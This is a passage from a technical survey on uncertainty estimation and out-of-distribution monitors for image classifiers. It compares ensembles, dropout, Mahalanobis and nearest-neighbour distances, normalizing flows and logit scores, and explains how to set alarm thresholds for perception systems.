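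We can calculate the size of this effect for the two Gaussians, where the log-odds are four times the distance from the boundary. Suppose three members place the boundary at x₁ = −0.2, 0 and 0.2. At the centre of a class, their disagreement is about 0.0001 bits. At x₁ = 0, they assign the right-hand class probabilities of 69, 50 and 31 percent, and disagreement is 0.07 bits. If the members are overconfident, with log-odds five times as steep, these probabilities become 98, 50 and 2 percent, and disagreement rises to 0.58 bits, almost as high as in the second row of the table. High disagreement near the boundary helps a monitor that has to reject likely errors, but it does not prove that an input is novel.

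Disagreement can also respond to novelty that a distance measure misses. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and treated red wines as novel. A random red wine got a higher epistemic score than a random white one 97 percent of the time with an ensemble and 98 percent with a version of SNGP. Red wines were easy to recognise because most lay far from the training data. When the test used red and white wines at matching distances from that data, the ensemble's result fell to 67 percent, which was better than SNGP's 55 and dropout's 53 but still far from reliable.

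### Does the split separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) is an early source for dividing a network's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. In the entropy version, disagreement among the members represents the epistemic part, and their average entropy represents the aleatoric part. The formula is mathematically correct, but researchers dispute whether its two terms measure different things in trained networks.

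Mucsányi and colleagues compared how the two terms rank images. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that allow the split, including ensembles and dropout. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but the researchers estimated that this accounts for at most 0.45. They concluded that the split fails in practice.

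Later results for particular applications and methods are mostly similar. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports rank correlations of up to 0.91 between the two kinds of uncertainty. The correlation fell when the researchers removed the samples with the highest total uncertainty, which they took as a sign that the models had learned to distinguish the two kinds. This is weak evidence, because removing samples with a high total tends to lower the correlation between its parts anyway. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared three types of Bayesian model and found that dropout separated the two kinds worst overall.

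Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to using the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates as the test. They used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty human labels per image. These labels show how ambiguous each image is (aleatoric uncertainty) and how much worse a network's prediction is than the best possible one (a measure of epistemic uncertainty). The two quantities had a correlation of 0.87, so highly correlated estimates may be accurate.

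This objection does not show that the split works. On two other image collections, the true quantities clearly differed and separate estimates could have helped. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method's scores were from the best possible trade-off between the two kinds of uncertainty. Combining a method's two estimates typically brought its scores only 4 and 9 percent closer to that trade-off on the two collections than using the better estimate alone.

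Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, generated labels from known functions so they could calculate the true uncertainties. For ensembles, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.36, which was 0.10 above the true value under one definition of epistemic uncertainty and 0.07 below it under another. Dropout's correlation of 0.50 was too high under both, by 0.24 and 0.08. The problem therefore seems milder than the ImageNet results suggested, at least for ensembles, but the models in these experiments predicted numbers from tabular data rather than from images.

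The dispute matters less for a monitor that only accepts or rejects outputs. Paplhám and colleagues show that thresholding the total risk, whatever its source, is the best way to minimise errors among the accepted outputs. In the first two rows of the table, the ensemble's estimated probability of error is one half, so the monitor should treat both outputs the same way. The split is more useful for choosing a fallback. If every member is uncertain how to classify a pickup, reporting "vehicle" may be enough, whereas strong disagreement between members may call for a more cautious response. There is currently little evidence that the split is reliable enough to guide that choice on camera images.

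### Changing the model or the input

An uncertainty monitor varies the model on a fixed input, whereas a robustness check perturbs the input to a single model. Schotschneider and colleagues therefore list the robustness radius under input monitoring and Monte Carlo dropout under output monitoring. The two methods often reject the same inputs near the decision boundary, but one can accept an input that the other rejects.

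In one example, three members have straight boundaries through the origin, one vertical and the others tilted three degrees to either side. The point (1, 30) is far above both Gaussians. It lies 0.57, 1 and 2.57 units from the three boundaries, so every member would pass a robustness check that requires a radius of 0.5. But one member assigns the point to the left-hand class with 91 percent confidence, while the other two assign it to the right-hand class with at least 98 percent. Their disagreement is 0.70 bits, out of a maximum of 0.92 for three members and two classes, so an uncertainty monitor would probably reject this output.

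The results reverse at (0.1, 0). All three members assign the right-hand class a probability of about 60 percent, so their disagreement is practically zero and a monitor that uses only disagreement accepts the output. The robustness check rejects it because the radius is only 0.1. A monitor that uses total entropy would probably reject it too, since the total is 0.97 bits.

Disagreement among ensemble members can also help detect adversarial inputs. An attack on one network may move an image just past that network's decision boundary but leave it on the correct side of another member's, which raises disagreement. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith, 2018) found that disagreement seems effective at detecting such images, but also found cases where dropout fails and proposed ensembles as an improvement. An attacker who knows all the members can try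 to fool them together. Unlike a robustness certificate, agreement among a few members does not guarantee that small changes to the input would leave the prediction the same.

### How the scores hold up as data shift

A network makes more errors as conditions move away from its training data, so its uncertainty should rise too. Researchers often test this with the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If outputs with 90 percent confidence are right only 70 percent of the time, the gap is 20 percentage points.

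Ovadia and colleagues set the pattern for testing uncertainty methods on distorted images. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images at five levels of strength. All methods became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. Ensembles were the most accurate, and under stronger distortion they also had the lowest calibration error. Five networks per ensemble provided most of the benefit, and making a single network larger did not provide the same benefit. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on validation images, worked well on undistorted images but much worse on heavily distorted ones.

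Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with four versions per method. The shifted images have the strongest level of distortion.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Calibration error, ordinary | Accuracy, shifted | Calibration error, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4 points | 55.8% | 32.3 points |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1 points | 57.8% | 25.1 points |
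| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7 points | 57.5% | 20.6 points |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2 points | 54.7% | 30.8 points |

The deep ensemble was again the best calibrated, and its average disagreement rose from 0.037 to 0.176. But its calibration error also rose, from under 1 point to about 21, so a confidence threshold chosen on ordinary images would probably let through many more errors than expected. The dropout results may understate the method's performance, because Zamyatin and colleagues describe enabling dropout only at test time, whereas Gal and Ghahramani developed the method for networks trained with dropout.

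Artificial distortions may not represent the changes a system encounters in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore tested eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as new medical scanners and different geographic locations. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks, whichever calibration method they used. Temperature scaling worked better under shift when applied to each member before averaging, but on several tasks this worsened calibration on ordinary images. The best results came from ensembles of networks that started from large pretrained models.

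Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can reveal a shift in the input that a single network's confidence does not. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), three networks marked tumours in 271 brain scans. Their disagreement rose by 31 percent under severe blur and 23 percent under severe brightness distortion, while a single network's confidence barely changed. However, disagreement became less useful for locating errors within a scan as the distortion grew.

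How a detector's uncertainty responds to unfamiliar images also depends on the type of network. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors on unfamiliar image styles, using dropout and a similar method that randomly skips whole layers. The two methods performed about equally well. On pictures of tattoos, Faster R-CNN's detection score fell by about 76 percent and its entropy nearly doubled. Entropy also rose for detectors that make predictions densely across the image, but they still appeared overconfident.

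Ensembles may be less useful when the shift is small. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) tested models that predict treatment effects. Under strong shift, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.83 for an ensemble of five and 0.45 for dropout. The ensemble's correlation fell to about 0.04 under both moderate and mild shift, probably because its members had learned nearly the same function, while dropout's was 0.21 under moderate shift and 0.42 under mild shift. These were not vision models, but the result is a reason to test an ensemble on mild changes, such as light rain, as well as severe ones.

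Single-pass methods can also lose their advantage under shift. In the agricultural comparison, DDU needed the least compute to run and was among the best calibrated methods on ordinary images, but its calibration deteriorated more than that of dropout or the *ST-LoRA* ensemble when the images changed.

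## Density and distance detectors

DDU needs only one run of the network because it compares an input's features with those of the training images. It rejects the input if its features lie where training features are rare. Many detectors work this way, on the assumption that a network is less reliable where it had little training data. Box monitors make a similar comparison using fixed limits, whereas the detectors in this section compute a distance or a density. These detectors differ mainly in how they describe the training data and how much of it they store. Unless stated otherwise, the acceptance rates below are for thresholds that accept 95 percent of familiar images.

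### The Mahalanobis distance

The ordinary distance to a class mean treats all directions alike, although features may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Suppose a class has mean zero and two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 2) and (2.8, 0) lie almost equally far from the mean, at distances of 2.83 and 2.80. The Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, which gives squared distances of

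2²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 17 and 2.8²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 1.96.

If the class is Gaussian, about 38 percent of its images lie further out than (2.8, 0), but only one in 4,900 lies further out than (2, 2).

With many features, the squared distance from an input x to class c is

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

φ(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the class mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed using the distance to the nearest class mean as the score. The monitor stores one mean per class and one covariance matrix for all classes, both computed from the training images without retraining the network.

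Box monitors ignore how neurons vary together, but the Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by including the covariance. In the two-neuron example, the large box accepted the point (0.75, 0.1), but the point's squared Mahalanobis distance is about 2,200, compared with an average of 2 for the four training images.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the basic score accepted 45 percent of house-number photographs, compared with 68 percent for a softmax confidence threshold. Lee and colleagues reduced this to 4 percent by shifting each image slightly closer to the nearest class, which helped separate familiar images from novel ones, and by combining scores from several layers. Mukhoti and colleagues object that tuning these steps relies on novel images, which a monitor's designer may not have. Lee and colleagues report that tuning without such images worked about as well.

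The distance works best if every class has the same Gaussian spread, and on some networks this is far from true. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied an ImageNet network with 87 percent accuracy whose feature vectors varied in length much more than a Gaussian fit predicts. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or novel. As a result, the detector accepted as familiar 58 percent of the images in NINCO, a collection of photographs screened to exclude familiar objects. It also had trouble with blank images, which often produce short feature vectors.

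The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. This cut the share of NINCO images accepted from 58 to 31 percent. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five collections of novel images, the average share fell from 42.5 to 34.9 percent, and 41 of the networks improved.

*MahaVar* (2026) reports that subtracting the overall mean before dividing feature vectors by their lengths made detection much worse on ResNet-50, a standard network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) proposes adjusting the lengths without making them all equal, and choosing the amount of adjustment using only familiar images.

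Discarding the feature vector's length also removes some protection. In the scaling argument by Hein and colleagues, an input's features eventually grow in a fixed direction as the input is scaled up. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance then grows without limit, but the distance computed from normalized features approaches a constant, which may be below the threshold.

### Nearest neighbours

A Gaussian can cover regions with no training images. The four images in the two-neuron example form two pairs, and their mean, (0.445, 0.386), lies in the gap between the pairs. The mean's Mahalanobis distance is zero, so the monitor gives it the lowest possible novelty score. Yet the nearest training image is 0.32 away, about twice the distance between the images in either pair.

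Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid this by storing the training features themselves. Their score is

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖,

where z is the input's feature list divided by its length and z₍k₎ is the k-th closest stored list. A large distance means that the density of training features is low. With n stored lists of m features each, the estimated density is proportional to k/(n r_k^(m−1)). Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single odd training image from making an input look familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

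Dividing each vector by its length is essential here. Suppose the store contains (10, 0), a familiar image gives (14, 0) and a novel one gives (8, 3). Before normalization, the novel image is closer to the stored vector, at a distance of 3.6 compared with 4 for the familiar image. Afterward, the familiar image is at distance 0 and the novel one at 0.36. In an ImageNet test, normalization reduced the share of novel images accepted from about 99 to 38 percent.

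The main drawback is the number of stored features, but a small sample can be enough. With all the ImageNet training features, the network and the search together took 10.5 milliseconds per image. With a random 1 percent of them and k reduced to 10, they took 7.0 milliseconds, and the share of novel images accepted rose by less than one percentage point.

Sun and colleagues also proved that thresholding this distance is equivalent to thresholding the estimated probability that an input is familiar. The proof assumes that novel inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions of familiar data. This assumption is doubtful on roads, where an unfamiliar vehicle is much more likely to resemble a familiar one than to have arbitrary features.

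The same method can locate a novel object within an image. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies it to segmentation networks, which label every part of a scene. The method scores each position by the average distance from its features to the k nearest in a library of training features. In the resulting map of scores, an unfamiliar object on the road can stand out even if the rest of the scene is ordinary.

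### Gaussian mixtures and feature collapse

DDU fits a separate Gaussian to each class and adds them up:

p(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c).

Here π_c is the share of training images in class c, and N is the Gaussian density with that class's own mean and covariance. A low total density indicates a novel input. Separate covariance matrices describe classes of different shapes better than a shared one, but they need much more data. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, too few to determine a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. A matrix estimated from so few images has no inverse unless the designer corrects it, for example by adding a small constant along the diagonal, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) does for a shared matrix.

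Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax output for judging ambiguity, because the mixture that best describes the features generally doesn't give the best class probabilities. The monitor can use the softmax output to check whether an input is ambiguous if the density is high, but should disregard it if the density is low.

All feature-based scores fail if the network gives a novel input the same features as a familiar one. This is called feature collapse, and it is why a detector that used only the first coordinate could not tell (2, 9) from (2, 0) in the two-Gaussian example. Ordinary training allows it because it rewards only features that separate the known classes, and additional training goals can make it worse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* reports that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls features towards their class centres, harms novelty detection.

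The proposed remedy is to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs:

K_L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − x′‖.

The upper limit prevents small input changes from moving the features too far, and the lower limit prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features. Residual connections, which add a layer's input x to its output g(x), can provide both. If g(x) changes by at most L times as much as x, the sum changes by between 1 − L and 1 + L times as much as x. Spectral normalization keeps L small by dividing each weight matrix by its operator norm.

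The lower limit can still be weak. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a version that sets L to 1 for each layer, which makes the lower limit, 1 − L, zero. Even with L = 0.5, ten layers guarantee only 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the original distance. Layers that reduce the number of values can lose information altogether. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) therefore leaves out an extra layer that would have reduced the features to 25 numbers.

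*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) points out that spectral normalization needs residual layers, and proposes comparing features with learned prototypes instead. Preserving pixel distances may also not be enough, because a change in brightness can alter an image's pixels more than a small unfamiliar object does.

### When unfamiliar images are more likely

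A normalizing flow estimates the density of the images themselves, which avoids feature collapse in the classifier. It is a second network, f, that transforms training images into samples from a standard Gaussian and can also run in reverse. The log-likelihood of an image x is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_Z is the Gaussian density. The second term measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles all distances in one dimension, for example, this term doubles the density. The monitor has to store the flow's weights and run every frame through it.

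Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the natural rule of rejecting images with a low likelihood can fail completely. They measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on house numbers. Over the 3,072 values in each image, this difference makes a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Images of a single colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.59 bits. Two other types of generative model also failed, and averaging five flows made almost no difference.

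High-dimensional geometry explains part of this. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but the squared distance of a sample from the centre averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. Samples from a narrower Gaussian with the same centre and variance 0.8 have an average squared distance of 2,458. Their log density under the standard Gaussian is therefore about 307 higher than that of its own samples, even though the standard Gaussian would almost never produce them. House-number photographs similarly have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that reducing an image's contrast also raises its likelihood.

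A typicality test rejects images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that the test cannot help if novel and familiar images have similar likelihoods. The test also scores images in batches and assumes that each batch is entirely familiar or entirely novel. Consecutive camera frames may fit this assumption better, but waiting for a batch delays the alarm.

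Kirichenko and colleagues found another cause in how flows process images. A common type of layer keeps some pixel values fixed and uses them to compute a shift t and a scale s for each remaining value x, which becomes (x + t) exp(s). A larger s increases the log-likelihood, but it also pushes the result away from the Gaussian's centre unless t nearly cancels x, so training favours layers that predict pixels accurately. Neighbouring pixels are usually enough to predict a pixel, whatever the image shows. A flow trained only on clothing could therefore also predict the pixels of handwritten digits.

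They first tried to block this shortcut by making layers predict one half of an image from the other, but the first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and later layers recovered it. Narrowing the networks that compute t and s worked better. A flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing, but one trained on celebrity photographs still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than the photographs.

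Training the flow on features from an ImageNet network helped more. Flows trained on features of face or house-number images separated those images from the other datasets almost perfectly. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features gave a random CIFAR-10 image a higher likelihood than a random house-number image only 73 percent of the time. Using features also makes the flow vulnerable to feature collapse again.

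Other remedies compare the likelihood with that of a separate background model or correct it for the image's complexity. More flexible flows don't necessarily avoid the problem, since *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports it for one continuous type of flow too. Kirichenko and colleagues also proved that two models can give every training image the same likelihood and still disagree about any finite set of novel images, so a flow that fits the training images well may still fail to detect novel ones.

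### Scores from the logits

Softmax confidence and the energy score are popular for novelty detection because they require no stored training data. Novel images often get lower scores than familiar ones, but neither score measures distance from the training data.

The maximum softmax probability is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap_c)),

where gap_c is the difference between the highest logit and the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all other classes. With two classes, it depends only on the logit margin. The energy score is log Σ_c exp(l_c), where l_c is the logit of class c, and it is always close to the highest logit. Papers often put a minus sign in front, so that a high energy indicates novelty. The logits (10, 5, 0) and (3, −2, −7) both give 99.3 percent confidence, but their energy scores are about 10 and 3. The energy score therefore contains some extra information, but ordinary training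 doesn't tie it to density, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged.

The two Gaussians show exactly what is missing. Apart from a constant, the log densities of the two classes are

−(x₁² + x₂²)/2 + 2x₁ and −(x₁² + x₂²)/2 − 2x₁.

The first term is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the softmax. A classifier can therefore use 2x₁ and −2x₁ as logits and still give the correct class probabilities. But only the cancelled term falls as a point moves up or down, away from the data. Without it, the energy score is 4.0 at both (2, 0) and (2, 9) and grows steadily with distance from the decision boundary.

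ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits in one score. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the length of the part of the input's feature vector that lies outside them. This length, multiplied by a constant α, becomes the logit of an extra "novel" class. The designer sets α so that the extra logit is, on average, as large as the highest ordinary logit on training images. The score is the softmax probability of the extra class.

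In the two-Gaussian example, a version of ViM that receives both coordinates would use x₁ as the main direction and |x₂| as the distance from it, with α at about 5. The "novel" class gets a probability of almost 100 percent at (2, 9) and 8 percent at the familiar point (2, 0.3). It gets 33 percent at the near-boundary point (0.1, 0), even though the distance there is zero, because the ordinary logits are small. ViM can therefore reject an input because it is novel or because it is ambiguous, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

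The table compares storage for an ImageNet network with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images.

| Detector | What the monitor stores | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means and one covariance matrix | 6.2 million |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of each training image | 2.6 billion (26 million for a 1% sample) |
| Gaussian mixture | A mean and covariance matrix for each class | 4.2 billion |
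| Normalizing flow | Weights of a second network | Depends on the flow |
| Softmax or energy | Nothing beyond the threshold | None |
| ViM | Main directions of the features and α | Up to 4.2 million |

### New classes that resemble old ones

Detectors are much better at recognising images that look completely different from the training data than images of new classes that resemble the old ones. On one ImageNet network, the normalized Mahalanobis distance accepted 1 percent of images from iNaturalist, a nature collection, but 47 percent of images from classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's. The nearest-neighbour detector had the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where, with a specially trained network, it accepted 2 percent of house numbers and 39 percent of CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other everyday objects and animals.

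A new class can share most of the features that the network uses to recognise an old one. An unfamiliar delivery vehicle may have the wheels, windows and outline of a van, and the network may not have learned the details that distinguish it from one. DDU performed poorly on ImageNet-O, a set of novel images selected because a network had confidently misclassified them. On two residual networks, it gave a random novel image a lower density than a random familiar one 59 to 63 percent of the time. On VGG-16, which has no residual connections, it did so 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

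One remedy is contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of novel images that the nearest-neighbour detector accepted from 29 to 11 percent, averaged over five fairly easy collections of such images. The 39 percent for CIFAR-100 was already measured with contrastive training.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is another attempt to detect similar classes. It fits one more Gaussian to all training images and subtracts the distance under that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. Features that vary as much within each class as across the whole training set cancel out, leaving the features that distinguish classes. This could help when a novel image is ordinary in most respects, but it also discards useful information. In the two-Gaussian example, x₂ cancels out, so the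 score is the same at (2, 9) as at (2, 0). Across the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested, subtracting the overall distance reduced the average share of novel images accepted only from 42.5 to 41.8 percent. With normalized features, it raised the share from 34.9 to 38.9 percent.

### Certified novelty detection

An attacker may be able to alter a novel image slightly so that a detector accepts it. A certified novelty detector can rule this out for changes up to a given size. For a novel input x, it proves that

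max_c p(c | x′) ≤ τ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

If the monitor requires a confidence above τ, it will reject every image in this region. An ordinary robustness certificate puts a lower limit on the logit margin, so the predicted class cannot change, whereas a novelty certificate puts an upper limit on the confidence and allows the class to change. If a network labels a dog as a truck, a robustness certificate proves that slightly altered images would get the same wrong label, while a novelty certificate proves that the monitor would reject all of them.

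Meinke and Hein proposed such a detector in 2019, in work that Sun and colleagues list among the methods that change a network's training. It combines the classifier with two explicit densities, one for familiar inputs and a broader one for everything else. If both kinds of input are equally common and there are C classes, the combined probability is

p(c | x) = (p_net(c | x) p_in(x) + p_out(x)/C) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)).

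Where the familiar density p_in is much lower than the broad density p_out, every class gets a probability close to 1/C, however confident the network is. If p_in/p_out is at most r throughout a region, the resulting confidence there cannot exceed (r + 1/C)/(r + 1).

This ratio is easy to bound for Gaussian densities. Suppose there are ten classes and two input dimensions, and p_in and p_out have the same centre, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 respectively. Within ε = 1 of an input at distance 6 from the centre, p_in is highest at distance 5 and p_out is lowest at distance 7. These values give r = 0.00025 and limit the confidence to 10.02 percent, barely above the 10 percent of an even spread over the classes. The limit is 38 percent for an input at distance 4 and 84 percent at distance 3, which is too high to be useful.

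Bound propagation can provide a similar certificate without explicit densities by computing an upper limit on the network's confidence over the whole region. The limit is useful only if the network has low confidence around novel inputs, so developers usually include such inputs in training.

Explicit densities could also describe features instead of pixels, but the proof would then have to allow for how far a change in the input can move the features. If they move by up to 12 units per unit of input change, a change of 0.3 could shift them by 3.6. For a point at distance 6 in the same example, the limit on confidence would rise from about 10 to 91 percent. Densities over pixels avoid this weakening of the limit, but they can do little about a new kind of vehicle whose image is as close to the training data as an ordinary car's.

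## Setting the alarm threshold and scoring a monitor

Most of the monitors described so far give each output a score, and the system rejects outputs that score above a threshold the designer chooses. In this section, a higher score means a more suspicious output. Before choosing a threshold or comparing two monitors, the designer has to decide what counts as a correct alarm.

### Novel inputs or wrong outputs

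Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection targets unfamiliar inputs, while out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection targets the network's own errors. The same monitor can be used for either, and only the test labels differ. If the network recognises a car in an unusually bright picture, rejecting the picture is a success for OOD detection but a false alarm for OMS detection. The OMS labels also change whenever developers retrain the network, because the new version makes different errors.

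Guérin and colleagues tested how well the two targets agree. They took familiar data from three collections of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) and paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine showed new classes, three had altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks. Testing these 27 pairings with two network designs gave 54 test cases.

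One evaluation used a hypothetical perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. In the median case with new classes, it caught less than 93 percent of the network's errors, and those it missed were all on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were distorted or attacked instead, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct outputs. It cannot reject a correct output with new classes, because every output on a new-class image is wrong.

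These results depend on the mix of images. Suppose a network misclassifies 7 percent of familiar images. If a test has equal numbers of familiar and novel images, the network makes 7 errors on familiar images for every 100 on novel ones, and the perfect detector catches 100 of the 107 errors, or 93 percent. If only one image in a hundred is novel, the network makes 693 errors on familiar images for every 100 on novel ones, and the same detector catches only 13 percent.

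Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, a box monitor, softmax confidence, the energy score, and versions of the last two with ReAct, which clips unusually high feature values. The ranking depended on whether the monitors were scored on detecting errors or unfamiliar images. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images, and the benefit of ReAct was most visible for errors. The box monitor needs no threshold. For the others, they used the threshold with the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of rejections that are justified. The comparison therefore doesn't address how to choose a threshold in advance.

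One reason for such changes is that an ordinary OOD test penalises a monitor for rejecting a misclassified familiar image, even though the rejection would stop an error. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared softmax confidence with GradNorm, a score computed from gradients, by the share of novel images each accepted. Softmax confidence was 27.5 percent worse when monitors were meant to accept all familiar images, but 16.6 percent better when they were meant to accept only the correctly classified ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that every detector it tested separated novel images much better from correctly classified familiar images than from misclassified ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022)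 proposes leaving misclassified familiar images out of tests for new classes, so that monitors are not penalised for rejecting them.

Building a monitor with misclassified images can also make it worse. One network in the study by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these seemed to lie far from the rest of their class, where they widen a box monitor's limits. Leaving out such images raised the average error recall of a simple box monitor from 75 to 77 percent, with precision still at about 68 percent. The gain is small, but it was consistent across the 54 cases and takes almost no work. Guérin and colleagues did not test this change on other types of monitor.

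### Reasons to keep a separate novelty alarm

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score monitors by the errors they catch. This is the right main target for a monitor that accepts or rejects outputs, but detecting novel inputs is still useful in itself because a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. For example, a network that can only guess between "car" and "truck" on a snow-covered road will be right about half the time. The OMS labels count rejecting a lucky guess as a false alarm, even though a car should not rely on guesses.

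Novelty also matters because the error recall and false alarm rate measured before release apply only to inputs like those tested. An OOD alarm can warn that conditions have changed too much for these figures to apply, even if the current output is right. Developers can also use these alarms to decide which images to collect for the next version.

Dario and colleagues' runway system has a separate monitor for each of the two aims, as well as a check on the aircraft's position. The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content, and rejects the image if any of these is outside its usual range in the training images. If each range excludes 1 percent of familiar images, the four together reject up to 4 percent. The OMS monitor is a box monitor on the network's internal values.

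They argue that an OOD monitor should not use the network's features or outputs. Otherwise an alarm could mean either that the image is unfamiliar or that the network has misread a familiar one. By this definition, most of what researchers call OOD detectors are OMS monitors. But simple image properties can't reveal an unfamiliar vehicle in ordinary daylight, so a strict separation makes new classes harder to detect.

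Training a network to detect new classes can also make it less accurate on altered images of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about images from an unrelated collection. This helped it detect most kinds of new classes, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 percent. A team that wants its network to keep working in rain may prefer not to train it this way.

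### From a tolerated false alarm rate to a threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to decide what share of correct outputs the system can tolerate losing to false alarms. The designer scores a set of correct outputs, sorts the scores, and places the threshold so that the tolerated share lies above it. With 1,000 correct outputs and a tolerated rate of 3 percent, the threshold lies between the 30th and 31st highest scores.

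These outputs should come from images that were not used to train the network or build the monitor. Training images tend to look less suspicious to the monitor than new ones, so a threshold based on them would reject too many correct outputs in use. The images should also come from the same cameras and conditions that the system will operate with. After setting the threshold, the designer needs a separate set of images to measure the false alarm rate, because the threshold was chosen to give a particular rate on the first set.

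*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), a paper on language models, gives a bound that also applies to perception monitors. If the designer tolerates a rate q on m independent correct outputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true false alarm rate is at most

q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

With q = 3 percent, δ = 5 percent and m = 1,000 outputs, the limit is 7.3 percent. With 10,000 outputs, it is 4.4 percent. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target takes about 18,400 outputs. The bound is conservative, since the typical deviation with 1,000 outputs is only about half a percentage point.

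A limit on false alarms doesn't limit missed errors. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains that familiar data are enough to set the false alarm rate, but balancing it against misses requires examples of what the monitor should catch. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, show how much the misses can vary. They configured two detectors, ODIN (which uses an adjusted softmax confidence) and SNGP, to reject 5 percent of CIFAR-10 images.

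| Novel images | Missed by ODIN | Missed by SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Small ImageNet photographs | 4% | 14% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 11% | 5% |
| House numbers | 51% | 5% |

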